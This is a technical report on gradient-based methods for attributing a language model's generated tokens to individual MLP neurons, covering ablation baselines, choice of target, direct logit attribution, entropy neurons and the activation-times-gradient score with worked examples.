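# Attributing Generated Text to Individual MLP Neurons with Gradients

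## Neurons, generated tokens and gradients

Gradient-based neuron attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much individual neurons in a language model contributed to the text it generated. The model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each token depends on hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, which are the units of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks inside every layer of the model. A researcher can estimate how much any one of these neurons, at a particular position in the text, contributed to a particular token. The result depends on what counts as a neuron and which number represents the token, so both need exact definitions.

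### From a prompt to the next token

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take a sequence of tokens and compute a probability for each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a series of additions to a running sum.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a learned table with one row of numbers per vocabulary item. The token's row, a vector with a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model, becomes the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each layer then adds two vectors to the stream, one from an attention block and one from an MLP.

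Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. At each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there (after a learned linear map) and adds the result to the current position's stream. Information therefore never moves to an earlier position, so a neuron at "France" can affect the prediction that follows "is", but a neuron at "is" cannot affect anything the model computes at "France".

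The model also rescales the vector before each block. Older models use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation; Llama 2 and many later models only divide by the root mean square. The model normalises the vector once more after the last layer. This complicates attribution a little because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the scaling of one neuron's contribution also depends on what all the others added.

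Finally the model multiplies the normalised vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged. So a neuron that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, even if it raises the chosen token's logit a lot. Researchers therefore often explain the difference between two logits, or the logarithm of a token's probability, instead of a single logit. The quantity they choose to explain is the *target* of the attribution.

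The program that runs the model then takes the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities. When it samples, the neurons account for the probabilities but not for which token is drawn. One run from input tokens to logits is a *forward pass*. To continue the text, the program appends the new token and runs the model again, so a fifty-token answer ordinarily takes fifty forward passes. This report explains the single-token case before turning to longer answers.

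### Plain and gated neurons

Write $x$ for the normalised residual-stream vector that enters the MLP at one position. In a plain MLP, of the kind found in GPT-2, neuron number $u$ computes

$$a_u = g(w_{\text{in},u} \cdot x + b_u)$$

and the MLP as a whole outputs

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u a_u \, w_{\text{out},u} + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The dot product measures how far $x$ points in the direction of the neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in},u}$. The nonlinear function $g$ turns this number into the neuron's *activation* $a_u$, which sets how much of the output vector $w_{\text{out},u}$ goes into the residual stream. The function may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) points out that without $g$, the MLP would collapse into a single linear map plus a constant. The paper also puts the MLP's share of each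 GPT-2 layer's parameters at roughly two-thirds.

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector $a$, after the nonlinearity and before the output weights. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total.

Llama's neurons are not plain, however. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out MLPs in which each neuron takes two dot products with the input and multiplies them. In the version called SwiGLU,

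$$a_u = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},u} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},u} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This takes three weight matrices where a plain MLP has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The gated model still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard in open models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as models that use it. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which replaces Swish with GELU.

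A gated neuron can have a large negative activation, because the gate's output is multiplied by a second factor that can be any number. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, and a plain GELU or Swish neuron's falls only slightly below zero (the minimum for Swish is about −0.28). Suppose the gate's dot product is 3, so that Swish returns about 2.86. If the other dot product is 4, the activation is about 11.4. If it is −4, the activation is about −11.4, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. Two negative factors can also produce a small positive activation. If the gate's dot product is −1, Swish returns about −0.27, and a second factor of −4 gives an activation of about 1.1.

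So a neuron's activation can be positive in two ways and negative in two ways. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and counted how often each sign combination occurred for every neuron. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that closely matches the token "again". Its gate and input weights are similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected its two factors to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. Instead, the gate was positive and the other factor negative in 67.7% of cases. Where these activations were strongest, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both factors were negative in 17.34% of cases, and the strongest of these activations occurred where "again" was the correct or a plausible next token.

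A neuron with a negative activation can still raise a token's logit, because its effect depends on the product $a_u w_{\text{out},u}$, and subtracting a vector that points away from a token raises that token's logit. The sign is also partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in},u}$ and $w_{\text{out},u}$ reverses the sign of all the neuron's activations without changing the model's output.

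The formulas hold at every token position, with the same weights but a different $x$. Neuron 500 of layer 10 may have an activation of 6 at "France" and 0.1 at "is", and the two values reach the output by different routes. The value at "France" can influence the next token only through attention in later layers, whereas the value at "is" goes directly into the stream from which the model computes the logits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore treat one neuron at two positions as two separate items. A 20-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B has over nine million such items to score.

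### Why the activation is the natural unit

Some earlier work used the word "neurons" for the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which are different from the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's MLP has 14,336 activations and an output of 4,096 coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum of all the activations.

The argument for preferring the activations starts with a network of two linear maps and nothing in between, $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. We can rotate the intermediate vector $xW_1$ by any rotation $O$ and build the reverse rotation into the second map without changing the function, since $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2 = xW_1W_2$. Every intermediate coordinate is then a mixture of the old ones. No set of axes is special in this network, so there is little reason to study a single coordinate.

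A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. If two neurons receive 1 and −1, ReLU outputs 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns 1 and −1. The results differ, so the axes along which ReLU acts are special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a *privileged basis* in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examines MLP activations because this basis makes each one more likely to be meaningful by itself.

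That argument is based on architecture and supports only "more likely". Arora and colleagues provide some evidence from a trained model. They looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. The sets they found among MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those among MLP output coordinates.

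The coordinates of the residual stream are not wholly arbitrary either. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each coordinate of one model's stream with the best-correlated coordinate of another's. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. They call the axes only partially canonical because the best rotation they found gave a much higher correlation than the original axes. They add that MLP neurons form a privileged basis by construction.

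### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the target with respect to an activation is the rate at which the target changes as that activation changes, including through the activation's effects on the rest of the model. If the target is $y$ and the gradient $\partial y/\partial a_u$ equals 0.5, then raising the activation by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.005. This rate holds for tiny changes around the activation's actual value, but it may not hold for a large change, such as setting the activation to zero.

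Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train these models, computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass. Estimating them by nudging each neuron and rerunning the model would take one extra run per neuron. Backpropagation starts at the output, where the derivatives are easy to write down. If the target is a single logit, its derivative is 1 with respect to that logit and 0 with respect to the others. If the target is the log-probability of token $t$, its derivative is $1 - p_t$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_s$ with respect to the logit of every other token $s$. The algorithm then applies the chain rule backwards through the unembedding matrix, the final normalisation and each layer from last to first, using values saved during the forward pass.

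At each layer and position the sweep arrives at a vector $\partial y/\partial r$, where $r$ is the residual stream just after the MLP has added its output. This vector already includes every later route to the target, attention to other positions among them. Since a neuron affects $r$ only by adding $a_u w_{\text{out},u}$, its gradient is a dot product:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_u} = w_{\text{out},u} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial r}$$

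The same vector therefore applies to all 14,336 neurons of a Llama layer at that position. A single backward pass covers all nine million items in the 20-token prompt and takes a small multiple of the compute of a forward pass. Each target requires a separate backward pass.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, which differs from contribution. For example, one neuron may have an activation of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, while another has an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.5. The target is more sensitive to the first neuron, even though that neuron has added almost nothing to the residual stream. To measure a neuron's contribution, one has to specify what the target would have been without it, which requires choosing an activation value to represent its absence.

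### A high score does not give a neuron's meaning

Even when a method correctly finds that a neuron did much to produce a certain token, that doesn't establish what the neuron does in general, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to an Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats widespread polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to explaining single neurons.

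Elhage and colleagues offer an explanation called superposition. A model may have more features to represent than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent most of the time, the model can give each one a direction spread over many neurons, with a little interference between them. They showed that this happens in small artificial networks, and that neurons with a single meaning can also form there. They were cautious about how much of this carries over to real networks.

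Selecting neurons by score does not avoid this difficulty. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in several language models and datasets, even the neurons most salient for a particular concept consistently behaved polysemantically. For example, a high score for the OLMo neuron described above would show that it mattered at some token, but one would still have to look at the text and at the signs of its two factors to learn whether it was responding to a coming "again" or a coming "meanwhile".

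## What happens to the output when a neuron is removed

A gradient score estimates something that a researcher could also measure directly, given enough computing time: how much the target changes when the neuron is absent. To measure this, the researcher overwrites the activation $a_u$ at one position with a baseline value $a'_u$, leaves everything the model computed earlier as it was, and reruns the rest of the model. This is *ablation*, and the effect of the neuron is

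$$\Delta_u = y(a_u) - y(a'_u),$$

where $y(a_u)$ is the target in the ordinary run and $y(a'_u)$ is the target in the altered one. A positive value means that the neuron raised the target. (Some papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign.)

Measuring every effect on the 20-token Llama prompt would take millions of partial runs, which is why the method uses gradients. The definition also doesn't specify the baseline or the target, and different choices can give very different values for the same neuron.

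### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that each unit of a neuron's activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Rome" after the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activation is 6 on that prompt, 2 on average over a large sample of text, and 5.5 on "The Louvre is in". *Zero ablation* then lowers the logit by 3, *mean ablation* lowers it by 2, and substituting the activation from the Louvre prompt lowers it by 0.25. All three results are correct, but they measure the effect against different baselines. The neuron raises the logit of "Rome" considerably on the Colosseum prompt, but it does almost as much on the Louvre prompt, so it explains almost none of the difference between the two.

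With a baseline of zero, the measured effect includes whatever the neuron adds on every input. A mean baseline keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only what varies with the text. If a neuron's activation is always 6, its effect under mean ablation is therefore zero, even if the model would work badly if it were set to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because there is nothing special about an activation of zero. Zero is the "off" state for a ReLU neuron, but a gated neuron's activations can be positive or negative.

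*Counterfactual ablation* takes the baseline from a second prompt that differs from the original in a chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer this because it controls for everything the two prompts share. Replacing activations with those from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt, while the Louvre prompt locates where it represents the landmark. However, the method can miss neurons that do the same thing on both prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", a neuron that promotes country names in general has much the same activation on both, so its measured effect is close to zero. The prompts also need to line up token by token. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that such pairs are fairly easy to build for artificial tasks but may be impossible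 to find for more general behaviour.

The direction of the replacement also matters. Overwriting an activation in the original run tests whether its value was necessary for the answer, while copying the original value into the run on the second prompt tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The second prompt consists of random words. Overwriting either the head's output or the neuron's activation in the original run destroys the answer, but copying only the neuron's activation into the second run restores it, and copying only the head's output does not. The effect $\Delta_u$ is a test of necessity.

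Li and Janson propose finding the baseline by optimisation. Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component's value with the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original, on average over a set of inputs. The difference that remains is the component's effect, and it shows how much the model depends on information from that component. The method only works with many inputs, because on a single prompt the best constant is the original activation and the effect is always zero.

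### Activations the model never normally produces

Optimal ablation is meant to address a problem with all the other baselines. Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can damage the output. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and it may also insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. If one neuron now indicates the Louvre while all the others still indicate the Colosseum, later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training. This conflict may cause part of any change in the target.

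To measure spoofing, Li and Janson ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 11.1% as much as zero ablation, and 17.7% as much as *resample ablation*, which uses the value from a randomly chosen input. All four methods remove all the information that the component carries about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. But a whole block adds far more to the residual stream than one neuron does, so these percentages may not apply to single neurons.

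In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama studied smaller units, the individual coordinates inside attention heads. They ablated a random half of these in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.05% to 49.71% with mean ablation, to 48.03% with zero ablation, and to between 17.93% and 27.01% with activations from random inputs. The resampled values were all ones that the units produce on some input, but together they did much more harm than the constants, presumably because they carried information about the wrong text. Setting each unit to its most common value did the least harm, leaving accuracy at 51.30%. In another model, RoBERTa, some units had two common values, neither of them zero, and the mean of such a unit can be a value that it rarely takes.

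Other interventions can also move a model's internal vectors away from their natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this for all three popular methods it examined, including adding the average difference between two groups of inputs. But this shift does not always explain an intervention's effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on Gemma 3's residual stream at two neighbouring positions shifted the vectors by comparable amounts and kept their lengths within the range found across ordinary inputs. The effects on the model's expressed confidence differed markedly, which general disruption would not explain. A similar control for a neuron would be to change a random neuron in the same layer by enough to move the residual stream equally far, then compare the effects.

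### Choosing the target

The earlier three-token example, in which adding 10 to every logit left the probabilities unchanged, holds for any amount $c$, because a common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_s e^{z_s+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_t}}{e^c\sum_s e^{z_s}} = p_t.$$

If the target is the single logit $z_t$, a neuron that adds $c$ to every logit still has an effect of $c$, which could be large. Using the difference between two logits as the target avoids this, because $(z_t+c)-(z_s+c) = z_t - z_s$. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the average of all the logits from each one.

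A logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, give the example of GPT-2 Small continuing "A report about the Impressionists". The model assigns 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have", so the logit difference is 3.1, the natural logarithm of 22. A neuron that favours both forms equally has no effect on this target, but one that favours the singular does. The log-probability of "has" would be a better target for studying why the model considered a form of "have" at all, because it compares "has" with the whole vocabulary, including the tokens that share the other 97.7% of the probability.

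The targets also differ in how much the starting point matters. Suppose that a neuron adds 2 to one token's logit and nothing to the others. Removing it has these effects:

| Token's probability with the neuron | Probability without it | Fall in logit, or in its difference from another logit | Fall in log-probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93.1% | 2 | 0.06 | 5.9 points |
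| 50% | 11.9% | 2 | 1.43 | 38.1 points |
| 1% | 0.14% | 2 | 1.99 | 0.9 points |

The log-probability hardly moves when the model is almost certain of the token, and the probability hardly moves when the token is very unlikely. Probability is therefore a poor target for finding neurons that suppress a token, since a token already near 0% has little further to fall. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns of this and recommends the logit difference for general use. The choice of target can also change the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 XL on factual recall, and the MLPs at the last token of the subject looked more important with probability as the target than with the logit difference.

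### Direct and total effects

The effect $\Delta_u$ is a *total effect*, because everything after the neuron may respond to the change. The *direct effect* is the effect of the neuron's own output vector on the logits, with the outputs of all later attention blocks and MLPs held fixed. A neuron at "France" in "The capital of France is" has no direct effect on the next token, since it can only affect that token through attention. A last-layer neuron at "is" has no later blocks to act through, so only the final normalisation can respond.

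McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of ablating each attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that required factual recall. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger, even though an ablation also deprives later layers of information. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated. The researchers traced the mismatch to later layers that partly compensated for the loss. A method that predicts direct effects well may therefore predict total effects badly.

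Papers differ on whether the final normalisation counts as a later component. McGrath and colleagues keep its divisor at the value from the ordinary run when they compute a direct effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, recompute the divisor after removing the component's output. The two methods can give very different direct effects.

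### Direct logit attribution

The version with a fixed divisor needs no rerun at all. The final residual vector is a sum to which the neuron has added $a_u w_{\text{out},u}$, and the unembedding matrix is linear. So the neuron's contribution to the logit of token $t$ is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the token's unembedding vector $e_t$:

$$\text{DLA}_{u,t} = a_u\,(w_{\text{out},u}\cdot e_t).$$

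This is *direct logit attribution*. In a model with a final normalisation, one also divides by the divisor saved from the ordinary run and absorbs the normalisation's other fixed, linear steps into $e_t$. For a logit difference, $e_t - e_s$ replaces $e_t$. The formula assumes a baseline of zero; for any other baseline, $a_u - a'_u$ replaces $a_u$.

For example, a gated neuron might have an activation of −11.4, and its output vector might have a dot product of −0.1 with the unembedding vector of "meanwhile". These two numbers multiply to 1.14. If the saved divisor is 2, the neuron adds 0.57 to the logit of "meanwhile", even though its activation is negative.

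How closely this matches the direct effect with a recomputed divisor depends on the component. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checks the approach on three neurons in one MLP of GPT-2 using path patching, which alters a neuron's contribution only on the direct path to the logits. The results differed in magnitude but led to the same conclusions. Baroni and colleagues found a larger discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. When they replaced every varying divisor in the model with a constant, fine-tuning along the way to keep the model working, the error fell to zero, so the changing divisor had caused all of it.

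### When a neuron acts only through the normalisation

To see how the error arises, suppose the final residual vector is $(3, 4)$, the normalisation divides by the root mean square, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.536$, so the logit is $3/3.536 \approx 0.849$.

Suppose that one last-layer neuron supplied $(0, 4)$. Its vector has nothing in the first coordinate, so direct logit attribution gives $0/3.536 = 0$. Removing the neuron leaves $(3, 0)$, whose root mean square is $\sqrt{9/2} \approx 2.121$, and the logit rises to $3/2.121 \approx 1.414$. The neuron's total effect is therefore $0.849 - 1.414 \approx -0.566$. It lowered the logit by making the vector longer, and with it the divisor. (A gradient that passes through the normalisation does register this, and activation times gradient gives about −0.543.)

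If we add a second token whose logit is minus the first coordinate, the two logits are 0.849 and −0.849 with the neuron, and the first token has a probability of about 85%. Without the neuron, the logits are 1.414 and −1.414, and the probability is about 94%. The neuron therefore lowers the first token's probability without changing which token ranks first.

Real models contain neurons of this kind. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a last-layer neuron with a large output vector whose effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. Intervening on it greatly increased the divisor of the final normalisation and made the distribution over next tokens more even, but hardly changed the ranking of the tokens. Such neurons are called *entropy neurons*, after entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

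Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, compared six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen ones. They set each neuron to its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final layer norm's divisor free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the divisor made a substantial difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect, but no significant difference for the random ones. The entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely along about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions (in suitably rotated axes) that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero. They also found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and several other models.

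Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with their altered models. Ablating three entropy neurons raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant divisors. So a fixed divisor seems to be a reasonable approximation for most last-layer neurons, but it can hide nearly all of an entropy neuron's effect.

### The "strict linearity" theorem

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses neuron scores to choose which layers to modify in order to change a fact that a model has learned. According to a theorem in its appendix, "Strict Linearity of Neuron Contribution", each MLP neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons in the logit space". If this held for ablation, one could predict the effect of removing any set of neurons by adding up their direct logit attributions.

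Yang and colleagues start their proof by writing the final residual vector as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs. This is correct for any single forward pass. They then write each MLP output as a sum over neurons of activation times output vector, which is also correct, apart from a constant in some models. They define the activation as that of a plain neuron, although Qwen3-8B, one of their two models, has gated neurons. The sum has the same form however the model computes the activations, so it also holds for gated neurons.

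The next premise is that the logit equals the dot product of the final residual vector with the token's unembedding vector. This omits the final normalisation, which both of the paper's models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-J, have. If the normalisation divisor is fixed at its value from the ordinary run, the contributions still add up, because each is divided by the same number. Removing a neuron changes the divisor, and in the example above the neuron's contribution would be zero under the theorem.

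The last step goes from the sum to a formula for any set $S$ of active neurons:

$$z_t(S) = z_{\text{base}} + \sum_{u\in S} a_u\,(w_{\text{out},u}\cdot e_t),$$

where $z_{\text{base}}$ collects the contributions of the embedding and the attention blocks. This assumes that the attention outputs and the remaining activations stay the same whichever neurons are in $S$. In general they don't, because later components take the residual stream as their input. Suppose that neuron A has an activation of 2 and adds 1 to the logit per unit. Neuron B, in a later layer, has the activation $\text{ReLU}(a_A - 1) = 1$ and adds 3 per unit. With $z_{\text{base}} = 0$ and no normalisation, the logit is $2 + 3 = 5$. According to the formula, the logit without A should be 3. But when A's activation is zero, B's is zero too, and the logit falls to 0.

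The theorem shows that direct contributions add up within one forward pass if all activations are held fixed and the final normalisation is either left out or has its divisor frozen. It gives the exact result of ablating neurons in the last layer of a model without a final normalisation, because neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another. GPT-J and Qwen3-8B both have a final normalisation, so this exact result does not apply to them.

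The scores that Yang and colleagues use in practice measure the change in a token's log-probability when they add a neuron's vector to the residual stream. They justify adding these scores as a first-order approximation, a weaker claim than strict linearity. Setting the top-scoring 1% of neurons to zero cut accuracy on related questions by more than 90%, while doing the same to a random 1% cut it by 9.47% in GPT-J and 8.19% in Qwen3-8B. This result supports the ranking of neurons but does not test whether their effects add up.

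Another of their experiments shows directly that ablating some neurons can stop others from activating. They distinguish "value neurons", which promote the answer, from earlier "query neurons", which contribute little to it themselves but activate the value neurons. In GPT-J they ablated the top 100 query neurons from layers 16 and 18. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19.

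## The activation-times-gradient score and its origin in Grad-CAM

Direct logit attribution takes little compute because it ignores everything that later layers do with a neuron's output. The activation-times-gradient score estimates the total effect of ablating a neuron, including its effect through later layers, but it assumes that the target changes linearly with the neuron's activation. One backward pass provides the gradients for every neuron.

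Take one neuron at one position. Let $f(v)$ be the target when we set the neuron's activation to $v$ and leave everything the model computed earlier as it was. If the actual activation is $a$, the effect under zero ablation is $f(a) - f(0)$. Finding $f(0)$ exactly would take another run, but backpropagation has already supplied the slope $f'(a)$, and near $a$ a smooth function stays close to its tangent line:

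$$f(v) \approx f(a) + (v-a)\,f'(a).$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ around $a$. Setting $v = 0$ gives $f(0) \approx f(a) - a f'(a)$, and rearranging gives

$$f(a) - f(0) \approx a\,f'(a),$$

which is the activation times the gradient. Earlier we compared a neuron that had an activation of 0.01 and a gradient of 2 with one that had an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.5. Their scores are 0.02 and 3.

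For any other baseline $a'_u$, the same steps give

$$s_u = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_u}.$$

The gradient is computed at the actual activation, so it does not depend on the baseline, and a researcher can try several baselines after a single backward pass. In the Colosseum example, the activation is 6 and the gradient is 0.5, so baselines of 0, 2 and 5.5 give scores of 3, 2 and 0.25. These scores equal the effects that ablation would measure because the example assumed that every unit of activation adds the same amount to the logit.

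### When the estimate is exact

The score is exact whenever the target changes at a constant rate between the baseline and the actual activation. This holds for a last-layer neuron at the final position if the target is a logit or logit difference and we keep the final normalisation's divisor fixed. The gradient is then the dot product of the neuron's output vector and the token's unembedding vector, divided by this fixed value, and the score equals the direct logit attribution.

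For a neuron in an earlier layer, we can substitute the expression for the gradient from the first section:

$$s_u = (a_u - a'_u)\left(w_{\text{out},u}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial r}\right).$$

This is the direct logit attribution formula with $\partial y/\partial r$ in place of the unembedding vector. This gradient includes the response of every later attention block and MLP, as long as those responses are proportional to the change.

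Often they are not. In the counterexample to strict linearity, neuron A had an activation of 2 and added 1 to the logit per unit, while neuron B had an activation of $\text{ReLU}(a_A - 1)$ and added 3 per unit. At $a_A = 2$, a small increase in A's activation raises the logit at a rate of 1 directly and 3 through B, so the gradient is 4. With a baseline of zero, A's score is 8, its true effect is 5, and its direct logit attribution is 2. The score is too high because B is inactive when A's activation is below 1, so the gradient there is only 1. With a baseline of 1, both the score and the true effect are 4.

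The normalisation example from the previous section involves a curve instead of a kink. The final residual vector was $(3, 4)$, the logit was the first coordinate after division by the root mean square, and one neuron supplied $(0, 4)$. If that neuron has an activation of 4 and an output vector of $(0, 1)$, the logit as a function of its activation is

$$f(v) = \frac{3}{\sqrt{(9+v^2)/2}}, \qquad f'(4) \approx -0.1358.$$

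The score is therefore $4 \times (-0.1358) \approx -0.543$, against a true effect of −0.566.

The error is only 4% partly by luck. The curve is steeper around $v = 2$ than at $v = 4$ and flattens out near zero, so the two discrepancies nearly cancel. With a baseline of 2, the score is −0.272 and the true effect is −0.328, an error of 17%, even though the activation changes by only half as much.

### Computing the scores

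To score every neuron in a model for one output token, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a target and a baseline. Run the model on the text and store each neuron's activation at each position. If the baseline comes from a second prompt, run the model on that prompt too.
2. Backpropagate from the target to every stored activation.
3. Subtract the baseline from each activation and multiply the result by the gradient.
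4. Rank the neurons, by signed score to find those that raised the target, or by absolute score to include those that lowered it.
5. Ablate the highest-ranked neurons one at a time, and compare the measured effects with the scores.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, call the last step verification. They count 2.7 billion neuron–position pairs in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Exact ablation takes one forward pass per pair, so it would take a month for one prompt and one target at 1,000 forward passes per second.

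Computing the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Using zero or a stored average as the baseline saves one forward pass. Verifying the top 1,000 neurons takes another 1,000 forward passes.

Verification removes neurons whose scores were too high, but it can't find neurons that have a large effect and a score near zero, because researchers test only the highest-ranked neurons. Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\*, a modified version of the score, to miss fewer of these neurons.

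Some targets that work in ablation experiments don't work with gradients. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In an ablation experiment, researchers can use it to compare the model's output before and after the change. But the gradient is taken in the unaltered run, where the two distributions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, zero. The slope at a minimum is zero, so every neuron gets a score of zero, however much damage its removal would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and use targets such as the logit difference instead.

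### From pruning to attribution patching

The activation-times-gradient score has more than one source. One version scores input tokens by multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient, and Ferrando and colleagues trace it to Denil and colleagues in 2015. The version for units inside a network appeared a year later in work on making image classifiers smaller.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to delete the parts of a network that mattered least. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a *feature map* or *channel*. VGG-16, one of the networks they pruned, has 4,224 feature maps. They write that the best way to choose which maps to delete would be to remove each one separately and record the change in the network's loss, a method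 they call the oracle. Because each deletion changes the network, the researcher would have to repeat all the measurements after every deletion.

They replaced the oracle with the first-order Taylor estimate. For a feature map with activations $z_1, \dots, z_M$ and a loss $C$, the importance is

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_m}\,z_m\right|.$$

Molchanov and colleagues drop the remainder of the Taylor expansion, mainly because it takes too much computation, and add that ReLU encourages a smaller second-order term. They also treat the feature maps as independent, while acknowledging that they aren't.

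An older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun and colleagues, 1990), dropped the first-order term that Molchanov and colleagues kept. Training drives the loss towards a minimum, where its gradient is close to zero on average, so LeCun and colleagues relied on the second-order term. Molchanov and colleagues argue that the product of activation and gradient still varies between examples even when its average is zero. Taking its absolute value on each example before averaging keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, so the average reflects how strongly the loss responds to that feature map.

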